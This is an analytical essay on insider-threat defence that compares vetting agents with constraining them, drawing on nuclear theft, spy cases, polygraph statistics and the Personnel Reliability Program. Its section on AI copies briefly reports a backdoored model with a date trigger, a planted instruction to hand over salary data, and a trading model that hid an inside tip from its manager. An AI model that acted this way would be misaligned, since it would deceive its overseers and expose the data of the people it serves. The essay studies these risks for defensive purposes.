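# Selecting Reliable Agents versus Constraining All Agents as Safety Strategies

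## The two strategies and the problem they address

An organisation that keeps something dangerous or valuable has to give some agents, whether people or machines, access to it. A uranium store needs technicians, a bank vault needs managers, and a company's computer network needs administrators, some of which are now AI programs. Organisations can reduce the risk that these agents cause harm in two broad ways. *Selection* means deciding which agents get access and removing those that prove unreliable. *Constraint* means limiting what any agent, reliable or not, can do alone or unobserved.

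A theft from a Russian nuclear plant in 1992 shows what each strategy would involve. Leonid Smirnov was an engineer at the Luch plant in Podolsk, where he weighed weapons-grade uranium and kept the accounts for it. Between May and September he carried about 1.5 kilograms of it home. He described the method in a 1996 Frontline interview, *Yuri Smirnov*, whose title gets his first name wrong. The plant wrote off about three percent of its material as unavoidable loss in processing. A careful worker lost less, and Smirnov kept some of the difference. When his colleagues went out to smoke, he filled a small vial and put it in his pocket, and he later walked out through a checkpoint that had no radiation detector. The plant didn't notice the theft, and police found the uranium by accident when they stopped some of his neighbours at a railway station over stolen batteries and searched him as well.

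A manager who relied on selection would ask whether Smirnov should have had the job, and on paper he should have. Camp, in *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider*, describes a respected employee with more than 25 years' service whom nobody was likely to suspect. A check at hiring would probably have found nothing, because there was nothing yet to find. A later check might have done better. Inflation had reduced the value of Smirnov's wages, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's 2020 guide, *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats*, lists debts and wage cuts among the pressures that staff assessments should look for. But inflation affected everyone at Luch, so that warning sign would have applied to most of the workforce.

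A manager who relied on constraint would change how the work was done instead of judging Smirnov's character. One person would weigh the uranium and another would keep the records. Nobody would be alone with the material during a smoking break. There would be a detector at the exit, and the allowance for losses would be small enough that 60 missing grams would be noticed. Camp thinks that a two-person rule, stronger physical security and a better security culture would likely have helped detect the theft or prevented it. This judgment is made in hindsight about a single case, but the security gaps at Luch were large enough to make it hard to dispute.

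Constraint has an awkward case of its own. In 2004 thieves took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, whose vault opened only if two managers worked together. Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, recount how the thieves kidnapped the families of two managers and forced both men to help. (Prosecutors later charged one of them with taking part willingly. He won an acquittal.)

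### Who counts as an insider

An *insider* is a person or AI system that misuses, or carelessly exposes, access it legitimately holds. Definitions vary, which matters when counting cases. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) limit the term to a person who abuses an organisation's trust in a way that could do harm, and add that the definition still works for AI if "entity" replaces "person". Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) uses a much broader definition in its *Insider Risk Mitigation Digital Learning*, which counts anyone with present or past authorised access as an insider, harmful or not. Every employee at Luch in 1992 was an insider under the NPSA's definition, while Smirnov is the only person there who has been named as one under the narrower definition.

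Insiders have advantages over burglars, which the IAEA groups into access, authority and knowledge. They can already enter the building, may be able to give orders that others will follow, and may know how the alarms work. They can also wait for the best moment. Much of constraint consists of dividing these advantages among people, so that the person who can open the store cannot also alter its records.

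### Before trust and after it

Martin, a former head of the British government's protective security agency, and Mercer, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, sort protective measures into three groups. *Pre-trust measures* come before an organisation decides to trust someone, and include checks on identity, criminal record and work history. *In-trust measures* come after it has granted access, and include monitoring, confidential channels for reporting worries about a colleague, and support for staff, which practitioners call aftercare. *Foundations* are capabilities that the other measures depend on, such as governance and culture.

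The scheme sorts measures mainly by when they apply. Selection changes which agents are in the set, while constraint changes what each agent can do, so a single category in the scheme can include both kinds of measure.

| | Selection | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trust | Checks on applicants; tests of an AI model before deployment | Deciding how little access the job needs |
| In-trust | Periodic reassessment; removal of staff whose reliability has changed | Two-person rules; searches at exits; software that blocks transfers of sensitive data |
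| Foundations | Managers who act on a bad report | Staff who follow the rules when nobody is checking |

Monitoring serves both strategies. A camera in the uranium store would have made it harder for Smirnov to fill a vial, and the recording would have given his managers a reason to take him off the job. The IAEA divides measures into preventive and protective, which doesn't match the division between the two strategies either. Its preventive measures include both vetting and limits on access, authority and knowledge, while its protective measures detect, delay and respond to an act already under way.

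Martin and Mercer think the three groups can be applied to AI with some adaptation. A model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's purpose and test results, serves some of the same purposes as a CV. Tools that flag odd behaviour by computer users could also monitor AI systems. They acknowledge that many established practices in personnel security have only a limited basis in evidence. Their scheme organises measures without showing that they work.

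### An expression for expected harm

Risk analysts commonly multiply the probability of an event by its consequences. A Nautilus Institute paper on insiders in nuclear command systems writes this as R = P × C. For a group of agents who all hold access, it helps to split the probability further:

**Expected harm = N × p × q × L**

N is the number of agents with access, and p is the chance that any one of them is unreliable, meaning that over some period it will attempt something harmful, deliberately or by mistake. The chance that such an attempt gets past the constraints is q, and L is the loss if it does. Selection lowers p. Constraint lowers q, and some forms also lower L, for instance by letting each worker reach only a small part of the stock.

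Suppose a store has 200 staff, and one in a hundred (p) will attempt a theft in a given year. Half of all attempts (q) succeed, and each success costs £1 million. The expected harm is 200 × 0.01 × 0.5 × £1 million, or £1 million a year. Vetting that halves p cuts this to £500,000, and so does a second person in the room who halves q. Both together cut it to £250,000. These numbers are invented, and real vetting may not come close to halving p, since that depends partly on the *base rate*, the share of unreliable agents in the group before any test.

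The expression is useful for keeping track of what each measure does. It is much less useful for producing a credible number, mainly because p is hard to estimate. In *Risk-Informed Management of Enterprise Security*, Durán, Wyss and colleagues call the likelihood of attack extremely uncertain and say that it depends on psychological factors, such as deterrence, that are hard to measure. Deterrence also links the factors in the expression, since a guard at the exit lowers q but may also lower p by discouraging attempts. Smirnov told Frontline that if a colleague had suspected him and said so, he would have understood that he could not go on.

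The value of q also depends on what the thief does, not only on the lock or detector. Smirnov made between 25 and 30 thefts, by Camp's count. If an exit check had caught one vial in ten, the chance of getting 25 vials past it would have been 0.9^25, or about 7 percent. Even a poor check can therefore stop a thief who steals a little at a time, provided the chances of being caught on each trip are independent, but insiders can often make sure they are not. Bunn and Sagan describe a Russian institute that switched off its more sensitive radiation monitor every Thursday because work in the building next door kept setting it off. Every insider knew this, so a thief among them could have waited for Thursday.

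### How reliable agents become unreliable

The factor p covers very different people. Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst convicted of espionage in 2001, had a lifelong fascination with spying and, according to the Justice Department report that Bunn and Sagan cite, few conventional moral restraints. He carried these lasting traits from post to post, and a good enough test might in principle have detected them before he did any damage. Smirnov said he had never taken so much as a bolt from the plant before 1992. His case was closer to a *situational failure*, which an agent's circumstances cause and which other agents of the same kind may not share.

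Most known human insiders seem to have followed the Smirnov pattern, at least in timing. Martin and Mercer report that most became active only after joining, and that deliberate infiltration is less common. In a study of computer sabotage that Bunn and Sagan discuss, 92 percent of cases followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal, demotion or dispute. Such figures cover only insiders who were caught, and patient infiltrators are presumably the hardest to catch. The distinction is also not clean, because Smirnov's colleagues lived through the same inflation and, by his own account, other people adjusted, some by going into trade. Something about him, or about his unusually easy access, made the difference.

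Motives vary, as does timing. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences. Among the 67 who began in 1990 or later, money was a motive for 28 percent and divided loyalties for 22 percent. About 60 percent volunteered, and foreign services, friends or relatives recruited the rest.

Some insiders mean no harm. The IAEA calls a worker "unwitting" if an adversary exploits him without his knowledge, as when he clicks a malicious link in an email that seems to come from a trusted source. NPSA cites harm from unintentional activity as one reason for revising its definitions. The Northern Bank managers, by contrast, knew what they were doing, but they were coerced and acted to protect their families.

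These differences affect both strategies. A malicious insider looks for gaps in the constraints, so q is higher for him than for a careless colleague, who finds a gap only by chance and has less reason to hide it afterwards. Coercion makes p depend on what outsiders decide to do. A manager with a spotless record may be an attractive target because the bank trusts him with a key, and the kidnappers can go after the second keyholder on the same night.

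### Models, weights, agents and copies

Most current AI agents run on large language models. A *model* of this kind is a mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what text is likely to come next. Its output depends on its *weights*, which are numbers, often many billions of them. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights to bring the model's outputs closer to what the developer wants. The weights then normally stay fixed until the developer trains the model again. They are stored as data, so anyone who has them can copy them exactly.

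An *AI agent* is a model together with software that lets it act. The software gives the model a task, carries out each step the model's output calls for, such as running a program or sending an email, feeds the result back to the model, and repeats. In an earlier RUSI commentary, *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, Martin and Mercer contrast agents, which do things in the world, with language models by themselves, which passively answer questions. Because an agent can act, it can hold access and therefore misuse it.

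A *copy* is one running instance of a model, with the same weights as other instances but its own instructions, memory and inputs. A company might run a thousand copies at once, with one paying invoices and another repairing software, and each having a record of only its own work.

A fault in a model's weights is a *shared defect*, because every copy has it. Martin and Mercer cite an experiment in which researchers trained language models to start behaving differently on a certain date, and later safety training failed to remove this deceptive behavior. If a company started a thousand copies of such a model, all of them would have the fault, however well each had behaved before that date.

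Copies can also go wrong one at a time. Some of these failures are situational. Well-meaning developers may keep editing one copy's instructions until it no longer does its job properly. Or an outsider may plant a message telling an AI system to forget its previous instructions and hand over the salaries of senior managers. The copy that reads the message may obey it, while a copy processing other documents never encounters it. Copies can also differ by chance. Models usually choose among likely words partly at random, so two copies with identical inputs can give different answers.

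The two kinds of fault can be hard to tell apart, because a defect shared by every copy may show only in those that meet the conditions that trigger it. Vulnerability to planted messages comes largely from the weights, so every copy may be open to the same trick even if only one has encountered it. In another experiment that Martin and Mercer describe, a language model acting as a stock trader received an inside tip, traded on it against company policy, and hid the real reason from its manager. They caution against reading human-style intent into this. A copy of the same model that received no tip would have had nothing to hide, and its record would have looked clean.

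They also sort AI insiders, as they do people, by whether the tendency to do harm arose before or after deployment. This roughly matches the distinction between shared defects and situational failures, with one important exception. A developer who retrains a deployed model and installs the new weights everywhere can give every copy a new defect on the same day.

The expression for expected harm still holds for copies of one model, but the average can mislead. If 200 agents each have an independent 1 percent chance of being unreliable, on average two will be unreliable, and rarely more than five or six. If the 200 agents are copies of one model, and that model has a 1 percent chance of a defect that makes them all unreliable, the average is still two, but there is a 99 percent chance that none are unreliable and a 1 percent chance that all 200 are.

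## Screening people before they get access

In screening, the earliest form of selection, an organisation gathers information about applicants and refuses access to those it considers too risky. How much this lowers p, the chance that a person with access is unreliable, depends on the test's accuracy and the pass mark, but most of all on how rare unreliable people are among the applicants.

### What screeners collect

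Most programmes draw on several sources. Investigators check police and credit records and talk to people who know the applicant. Interviewers ask about past conduct, and psychologists may give written tests. Some security agencies add a polygraph test.

The CIA used nearly all of these checks on Aldrich Ames, who later sold the Soviet Union the names of its agents there. *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, 1994) reports that he passed a polygraph in 1962, admitting that he and a friend had drunkenly "borrowed" a delivery bicycle from a liquor store. Police and credit records showed nothing against him. A later psychological assessment rated him poorly for recruiting agents because he seemed to be a loner, but this concerned his aptitude, not his honesty. He began spying in 1985, 23 years after that first polygraph, so the early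 screeners may have missed nothing.

A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions, and the examiner uses changes in those responses to infer whether the person is lying. The fullest review of the method is *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), by a committee of the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body. No bodily response is unique to lying, so an honest person who fears being disbelieved may react just as a liar would. Screening is harder than investigating a specific incident because the questions are less precise. A detective can ask whether a suspect took a particular file home yesterday, but a screener has to ask something like whether the person has ever revealed classified information, which two honest people may understand differently. Screening applicants also means predicting future conduct from past conduct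 of a different kind, and the review found no explicit theory of why, for example, past drug use should predict giving away secrets.

### How a score becomes a decision

Someone then has to decide from all this whether to grant access. The committee asked the US Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, for the manual that was supposed to explain how. Officials first said the manual was restricted and later said they were still writing it. As far as the committee could tell, no agency had written standards for weighing a polygraph result against other evidence, and staff relied on their own judgment.

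To see the trade-off, suppose a test gives everyone a single score, with higher scores being more suspicious. Spies score higher on average than loyal employees, but the two groups overlap. The *accuracy index* measures how well the test separates them. It is the chance that a randomly chosen spy scores higher than a randomly chosen loyal employee, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, an index of 0.90 means the average spy scores about 1.8 standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) above the average loyal employee.

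The organisation must choose a threshold above which people fail. A low threshold, which the committee calls "suspicious", catches most spies but also fails many loyal people. A high threshold, which it calls "friendly", spares the loyal people but lets most spies through. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, whereas a better test can reduce both.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

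The committee illustrated the choice with an imaginary workforce of 10,000 that includes 10 spies, and a test with an accuracy index of 0.90. At the suspicious threshold, 8 of the spies (80 percent) and 1,598 of the loyal employees (16 percent) fail the test. About one in 201 people who fail is a spy.

At the friendly threshold, the test fails 20 percent of the spies and 0.4 percent of the loyal employees. Of the 41 people who fail, 2 are spies and 39 are *false positives*, reliable people whom the test wrongly marks as unreliable. The share of spies among those who fail rises to 4.9 percent, but the other 8 spies pass.

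Bayes' rule gives the same answers for any test and any group:

**P(spy | fail) = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))**

Here b is the base rate, s is the share of spies who fail, and f is the share of loyal people who fail. For the suspicious threshold this is (0.8 × 0.001) / (0.8 × 0.001 + 0.16 × 0.999), or about 0.005. Odds may make this easier to follow. Before the test, the odds that a given employee is a spy are 1 to 999. A spy is five times as likely to fail as a loyal person (0.8/0.16), so a failure multiplies the odds by five, to about 1 to 200. The failure is real evidence, but spies are so rare that the person who failed is still almost certainly loyal.

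These results depend mostly on the base rate, the share of people tested who are guilty. If 10,000 criminal suspects took the same test and half of them were guilty, between 83 and 98 percent of those who failed would be guilty, depending on the threshold. A test that looks excellent to a detective would therefore look hopeless to a personnel officer. If the test still caught 8 of the 10 spies in the workforce, it could fail only about one loyal employee in 1,250 for spies to make up half of those who failed. In the example, it fails one in six.

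A pass is also weak evidence. At the friendly threshold, the chance that someone who passed is a spy is 8 in 9,959, or one in 1,245, compared with one in 1,000 before the test. The test classifies more than 99.5 percent of people correctly at that threshold, but passing everyone without testing them would classify 99.9 percent correctly.

The example makes the polygraph look better than it is. The committee based its accuracy estimates on 57 studies of specific incidents, mostly mock crimes, and thought those studies overstated accuracy in the field. There was almost no evidence on screening itself. The committee also expected serious spies to be very rare, noting that the FBI had caught one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history. The true number of spies is certainly higher, but even if one agent in 10,000 were a spy, the suspicious threshold would fail about 2,000 loyal people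 for every spy it caught.

Agencies seem to have responded by running polygraph tests leniently, so that few people fail. The Defense Department reported that 290 of the 8,784 people who took its counterintelligence examinations, or 3 percent, reacted significantly or disclosed something of substance. After Hanssen's arrest, the FBI tested about 700 of its staff and had unresolved results for fewer than 1 percent. The National Research Council committee concluded that most serious spies would pass tests run in this way. The CIA had tried the opposite policy. At one time it had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, which left officers effectively suspended, some for years, and badly damaged morale.

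### What a second test would add

Doctors face the same problem with rare diseases. They commonly use a cheap first test that flags many healthy people, then give those people a more accurate one. An organisation could do the same and act only on people who fail both tests, or it could give everyone both tests and act on anyone who fails either. The table adds a second test to the committee's example. This test is as accurate as the first, uses the suspicious threshold, and makes errors unrelated to those of the first.

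| Rule | People who fail | Spies among them | Share of failures who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test, suspicious threshold | 1,606 | 8 | 0.5% |
| One test, friendly threshold | 41 | 2 | 4.9% |
| Two suspicious tests, must fail both | about 262 | 6.4 | 2.4% |
| Two suspicious tests, failing either is enough | about 2,951 | 9.6 | 0.3% |

Independent tests could help a good deal. Suspecting only people who fail both tests cuts the number of loyal people under suspicion from 1,598 to about 256, but misses between one and two more spies. Adding a third independent test would leave about 46 people under suspicion, 5 of them spies. That is nearly the same number of people as fail the single friendly test, but it includes more than twice as many spies.

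Independent second tests are hard to find. The committee knew of no test more accurate than the polygraph that could serve as the second one, and it found no serious research on combining several methods. Repeating the polygraph would help little, since an honest but nervous person may fail both times and a calm liar may pass both times. If the two tests made exactly the same errors, the organisation would still have 1,606 suspects, 8 of them spies. A full investigation is more independent, but the organisation would have to carry out 1,606 of them. The committee understood that the Energy Department's follow-up inquiries almost always cleared anyone who had not confessed.

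### Written integrity tests

Employers have much more data on written integrity tests than on polygraphs, because the misconduct these tests screen for is common enough to measure. *Overt* tests include direct questions about attitudes to theft and sometimes about past theft, while *personality-based* tests measure traits such as dependability. Researchers report a test's *validity* as the correlation between scores and later behaviour, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

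Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt pooled 665 such correlations, covering 576,464 data points, in *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests* (1992), published in a journal as *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (1993). The average for all kinds of workplace misconduct was .47, but it mixes very different studies. The figures that matter for screening come from studies that tested applicants, waited, and then measured misconduct from outside sources such as employers' records. These validities were lower, at .39 for overt tests and .29 for personality-based ones. For theft alone, the validity of overt tests was only .13.

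Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012) re-examined the question in *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, using 104 studies, and found an overall correlation of .32 between test scores and misconduct. The correlation was .42 when people reported their own misconduct, .15 when researchers used employee records, and .11 when other people reported it. The two teams' estimates differed more for job performance, where the earlier team found .41 and Van Iddekinge's found .15.

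The results differ partly because Van Iddekinge and colleagues admitted only studies that met professional standards for validating tests. *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012), their later reply to critics, reports that only about 30 percent of the earlier team's studies that they could obtain qualified. They also worried about the field's reliance on unpublished data from companies that sell the tests. Among studies of job performance, those by test publishers gave an average correlation of .27, compared with .12 for those by other researchers. Statistical corrections also contributed to the difference. In one of the earlier team's analyses of job performance, correcting for imperfect measurement and for the narrow range of people studied raised the average correlation from .28 to .46. The main correction in the later analysis raised its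 job-performance figure only from .12 to .15.

The original team, Ones, Schmidt and Viswesvaran (2012), objected in *Integrity tests predict counterproductive work behaviors and job performance well* that the new analysis covered only part of the evidence and included some scales that were not integrity tests. Harris, Jones and colleagues (2012), writing for the test publishers in *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"*, thought the new analysis had confirmed a meaningful link between integrity tests and misconduct, and attributed its more cautious conclusions to its limited scope.

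How studies treat self-reports is perhaps the most important issue for security. A person who admits bad attitudes on a test may also admit bad behaviour on a questionnaire, which would raise the correlation between the two even if the test could not identify a determined liar. Ones and colleagues, however, point out that employers fail to discover many thefts, so official records understate how well the tests work. Both arguments are reasonable, but a saboteur who wants the job has a strong reason to lie on the test, so studies of applicants that use measures other than self-reports are the better guide.

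### From pilfering to sabotage

Suppose a tenth of applicants would steal, and an employer rejects the fifth with the worst test scores. If scores and the tendency to steal both follow bell curves, a correlation of .39 between them means that roughly 21 percent of those rejected would have stolen. With a correlation of .13, the figure is roughly 13 percent, barely above the 10 percent the employer would get by rejecting applicants at random.

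Suppose that the test predicts sabotage as well as it predicts theft, with a correlation of .13, and that 10 of 10,000 applicants are future saboteurs. By turning away 2,000 people, the employer would exclude three or four saboteurs, compared with two if it rejected the same number at random.

Even this may be generous, since nobody has shown that the validity carries over. Ones and colleagues suspect that integrity tests mostly measure general conscientiousness, which would explain why they predict broad misconduct better than theft. Some spies do have poor work records. Ames drank heavily, filed his accounts late and once left a briefcase of classified papers on a subway train. But so many of his colleagues had troubles that these faults barely set him apart. An investigator who reviewed 90 employees in one CIA office during a related search for a spy complained that there were "so many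 problem personalities" that no one stood out. Hanssen, by contrast, had no drinking, drug or gambling problem and went to mass every day.

Ones and colleagues have a good reply to part of the base-rate argument. An employer with more applicants than jobs has to turn people away anyway, and will reject more honest people by ignoring a valid test than by using it. This holds for a shop with 50 applicants for 5 jobs, but not for a weapons laboratory testing scientists it already employs, where everyone who passes stays and the laboratory loses a trained person with each false positive. The polygraph committee likewise thought false positives less harmful before hiring than after, and less harmful for a baggage screener than for a nuclear physicist. Where good candidates are plentiful, a threshold that flags many people can make sense even for a mediocre test.

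### Ames and Hanssen

These calculations treat a person's score as fixed, but people can prepare for a test they know about. Ames took two polygraphs while he was spying. In May 1986 he reacted when the examiner asked whether a foreign service had ever tried to recruit him. He explained that he worked on Soviet matters and worried about being approached during his upcoming posting to Rome. The examiner accepted this, ran the questions again and passed him. In April 1991 he reacted to a question about concealing contacts with foreigners. The examiner ended the session as incomplete, and four days later Ames passed with a different examiner.

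Ames doesn't seem to have used any special technique to beat the polygraph. He said that the KGB never trained him to do it and just told him to relax. Several current and former CIA polygraph examiners blamed their colleagues for being too friendly, which they said left him with no fear of detection. FBI specialists who read the 1986 charts in 1993 saw unresolved signs of deception, though by then investigators had good reason to look for them.

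Ames prepared more elaborately for questions about money. He had received well over a million dollars and had paid $540,000 in cash for a house. He told colleagues that his wife's family was rich, and he had a notarised letter drawn up that made the house look like a gift from his mother-in-law. He expected somebody to ask about it, but nobody did. The 1991 examiner asked only routine questions about finances, because investigators wanted the test to look ordinary, and the findings of Ames's new background investigation went to the security office on the day of the first session.

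According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the pass then made the investigators less suspicious of Ames. A thinly sourced report from Bogotá also seemed to support the story about his in-laws, and that autumn the investigators put their inquiry into him on hold. The pass should not have carried much weight. Ames was one of 29 employees whom a joint CIA and FBI team picked out for priority attention in 1991. If each had been equally likely to be the spy, a pass at the friendly threshold in the earlier example would have lowered the probability that it was Ames from one in 29 to about one in 36.

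Hanssen never had to dodge a polygraph, although writers sometimes pair him with Ames as a spy who did. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General found in *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003) that in his 25 years at the Bureau, nobody asked him to take one or to complete a financial disclosure form. Because he faced no such checks, he put KGB cash into a savings account in his own name at a bank a block from FBI headquarters.

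Hanssen is also a hard case for screening at entry. The inspector general believed that the flaws Hanssen brought to the FBI probably mattered more to his first decision to spy than anything that happened there. Yet he looked like a sound applicant, with a business degree, an accountant's qualification and four years in the Chicago police. The initial background check revealed neither his insecurity nor his fascination with espionage. Even if it had, it is not obvious what the FBI should have done. He liked James Bond films and owned a pistol of the kind Bond carried, but many loyal people share such tastes, so they are a weak warning sign.

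### Deterrence and admissions

Defenders of polygraph screening can accept all the arithmetic and still support the test because, they argue, it deters spies from applying and employees from becoming spies, and it leads people to confess things no investigator would have found. Each of these effects could lower p even if the machine detected nothing.

Statements by both spies offer some support for the idea that the risk of being caught deters spying. Ames said that he might not have started in 1985 if he had known he would face a polygraph the next year. Hanssen told his debriefers that he would never have spied if he had thought the risk of detection was very great. After Ames's arrest in 1994, FBI security managers proposed random polygraphs, but the Bureau's leaders refused, largely because they were concerned about false positives. Hanssen resumed spying in 1999. A random test might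 have deterred him, although he said financial disclosure would have deterred him most.

This testimony calls for some caution, because captured spies have reasons to blame lax security, and the inspector general did not believe everything Hanssen said about his motives. Ames's conduct also casts doubt on his account, since he kept spying even though he knew by 1991 that the CIA retested its staff every five years. He said that passing a test in 1986 had given him confidence. The threat of a test may do more to deter people from starting to spy than to make active spies stop, and passing may remove the fear altogether.

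Officials at several agencies told the National Research Council committee that the polygraph uncovered more disqualifying conduct than background checks or other methods did. The committee accepted that people confess during examinations, but it considered the evidence anecdotal. It found no evidence that the polygraph produced more confessions than a *bogus pipeline*, an inert machine that people believe to be a polygraph. A true confession is useful whatever prompted it, but it is far from clear that the people who confess are the ones who pose the greatest risk. Aldrich Ames, who later spied for the Soviet Union, had admitted during a polygraph examination to taking a bicycle.

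The committee thought it likely that polygraph screening had some value of this kind, but noted that there was little research on deterrence. The prospect of a false accusation may also drive away honest applicants with rare skills, as well as spies. The benefit depends on people believing that the test works, since otherwise they will neither fear it nor confess. But security officials, who take the test too, have to know how poorly it detects spies, or they will relax other precautions for anyone who passes.

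## Evaluating people after they are admitted

A screener judges an applicant once, but the job may last thirty years. Organisations that handle nuclear weapons therefore keep evaluating people after hiring them, and remove those whose reliability has declined. This is still selection, and it lowers p by shortening the time an unreliable person keeps access. Its success depends on whether people notice changes, report them and act on the reports.

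### Why many insiders turn after joining

Like Martin and Mercer, the Nautilus Institute paper reports that most known insiders turned only after joining, citing studies by an American infrastructure council, Britain's protective security agency and the US intelligence community. It concludes that periodic checks and monitoring matter even more than the first screening. Abrams (1986), in *Sources of Human Instability in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, quotes a similar observation from 1963 that the navy's most dangerous situations had involved people who showed no psychiatric disturbance when they first took up sensitive duties.

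Screening itself produces part of this pattern, because an employer who rejects applicants with visible problems is left with people whose problems appear later. Length of employment also contributes. Suppose that one recruit in 1,000 arrives with bad intent, and that one employee in 1,000 develops it each year. If everyone stays for 20 years, about 20 of the original 1,000 will have developed bad intent on the job, compared with the one who arrived with it.

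Outsiders also have little reason to approach someone who has no access yet. The Nautilus Institute paper discusses a survey of terrorist threats that lists four routes to an insider attack. Only one begins before hiring, when a group plants a member. In the other three, a group recruits an employee, an employee approaches a group, or an employee acts alone.

The work itself can also harm people's mental health. Missile launch crews in the 1980s spent up to a year of a four-year tour in underground bunkers, according to Abrams. He also cites a comparison in which submarine crews had twice the rate of psychiatric illness between 1968 and 1973 as surface sailors who had passed the same health screening. Months of confinement are a more obvious explanation than differences the screening missed, though such differences may have existed.

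### How the Personnel Reliability Program works

A *personnel reliability program* certifies people for dangerous duties and keeps evaluating them while they serve. The US military's program for nuclear weapons is the best documented. Its rules are in the Department of Defense manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), last amended in May 2022. The department, since renamed the Department of War, still listed that version as current in mid-2026 in its official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*.

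Officials first classify the jobs. Someone in a *critical* position has access to a weapon and the technical knowledge to misuse it undetected, could help cause a launch, or controls launch codes. Someone in a *controlled* position has access without that knowledge, or guards the weapons. A cook on the same base needs no certification. Under the manual, commanders are also supposed to keep the number of certified positions to a minimum, which is a form of constraint.

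A *certifying official*, usually the unit's commander or someone close to the work, then decides on each candidate. This official reads the personnel file and a background investigation, gets advice from medical staff who have screened the health records, and interviews the candidate in person. Candidates also take drug tests. Under the manual, the official makes an "overall common sense judgment" about the whole person, without a score or pass mark.

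After certification, people undergo what the manual calls continuing evaluation. The certifying official has to observe them often, on and off duty, and investigators repeat the background check every five years. Everyone in the program must report their own problems and those of colleagues. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024) also requires a drug test every calendar year for military members, and says that failing to report may cast doubt on a person's own reliability. Someone who has not been observed for more than 60 days, for example because of a deployment, goes through a records check and an interview before returning to nuclear duty.

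If a concern arises, the certifying official can suspend the person for up to three months, and can extend the suspension to a year. Some suspensions are mandatory. For example, the official must suspend anyone suspected of suicidal behaviour until a mental health assessment is complete. If the official decides that the person no longer meets the standards, the next step is *decertification*, or removal from the program. The official gives written reasons within 15 working days, and a more senior officer reviews the decision. Removal is mandatory for drug trafficking, a severe substance use disorder, loss of a security clearance and, as a catch-all, loss of the official's confidence in the person.

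People who have been removed can return. Someone removed for an alcohol use disorder must first complete treatment, follow a year of aftercare and get a favourable psychological evaluation. The head of the service or agency must then approve the return, and the person goes through certification again from the start.

Suspension reduces the harm done by false positives, which is a serious problem with screening. A reliable technician who is wrongly suspected is kept away from weapons for a few months, whereas a failed polygraph could end a career, so officials can act on weaker evidence. The Department of the Air Force says that removal is not a punishment. But decertification goes on a permanent record, so a sergeant who fears it has a reason to hide his drinking and avoid the doctor.

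### Removals from 1975 to 1990

The most complete public figures are old. Abrams, a Stanford University physician who studied the risk of accidental nuclear war, compiled them from the Defense Department's annual reports for *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (1991).

| Year | People in the program | Decertified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
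| 1980 | 114,028 | 5,327 | 4.7% |
| 1983 | 104,772 | 5,085 | 4.9% |
| 1986 | 97,693 | 2,531 | 2.6% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

Officials removed between 4 and 5 percent of people each year until 1983, and about 3 percent by 1990. Drug abuse was the most common reason over the whole period, accounting for 30 percent of about 66,000 removals. Mental, physical or character traits accounted for 20 percent, courts-martial and similar misconduct for 16 percent, poor attitude for 15 percent, alcohol for 11 percent and negligence for 8 percent.

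The fall after 1983 could mean that officials had become laxer, that they were screening better at entry, or that people were behaving better. Abrams found no evidence of laxity and attributed the fall mainly to drug testing and the "zero tolerance" policy that the military adopted in 1981. Survey data fit this account: nearly 40 percent of service members aged 18 to 25 said in 1980 that they had used drugs in the past month, compared with about 14 percent in 1985. Earlier surveys had found similar rates among civilians of the same age, but in 1985 the civilian rate was 29 percent. This is fairly good evidence that regular testing changes behaviour. However, the data cover the armed forces as a whole, and people who feared the new policy may have become less willing to admit drug use.

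The 1990 figure of 1,900 is the number of people officials removed over the year, so it does not support Abrams's more alarming conclusion that there were "at least 1,900 unstable individuals" in the nuclear forces at any one time. The number serving on a given day depends on how long each person stayed in post after becoming unreliable. If the average was three months, about 475 were serving at any one time. If it was two years, the figure was about 3,800. Not all of those removed were unstable in the ordinary sense either, since only about 27 percent of removals in 1990, roughly 500 people, were for psychiatric or behavioural problems.

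The count also leaves out everyone whom officials missed. If they never remove a reliable person by mistake, then

**Removals in a year = N × u × d**

where N is the number of people in the program, u is the share who are unreliable at some point in the year, and d is the chance that officials catch and remove such a person. The 1990 figures fix only the product of u and d, at 2.9 percent. Perhaps 3 percent of the force was unreliable and officials caught 95 percent of them, which would have left about 100 in place. Or perhaps 30 percent was unreliable and officials caught fewer than one in ten, which would have left about 18,000. The second case is far-fetched, but nothing in the removal figures rules it out. A high removal rate can mean sharp-eyed supervisors or poor screening at entry, and a low rate can mean a healthy force or a blind one.

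Some evidence suggests that officials missed unreliable people, or knew about them and kept them. Abrams's earlier paper describes a 1982 congressional inquiry into an army nuclear missile battalion. A husband and wife who sold marijuana there said that 125 others in the unit were users. Of these, 23 were in the reliability program, where they stayed because officials lacked hard evidence against them. At another missile site, a company commander spent three months ignoring a subordinate's request for drug testing, knowing that he was unlikely to get replacements for anyone he lost.

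Drug use is the only cause of removal for which d can be at least partly measured, because everyone takes the test whether or not a colleague has complained. For the other causes, the official statistics still do not separate u from d. The annual report form in the current Department of Defense manual has entries for the number of people each service certified, removed and reinstated, but none for harmful acts by people the program had judged reliable.

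### Bangor, 1989 and 1990

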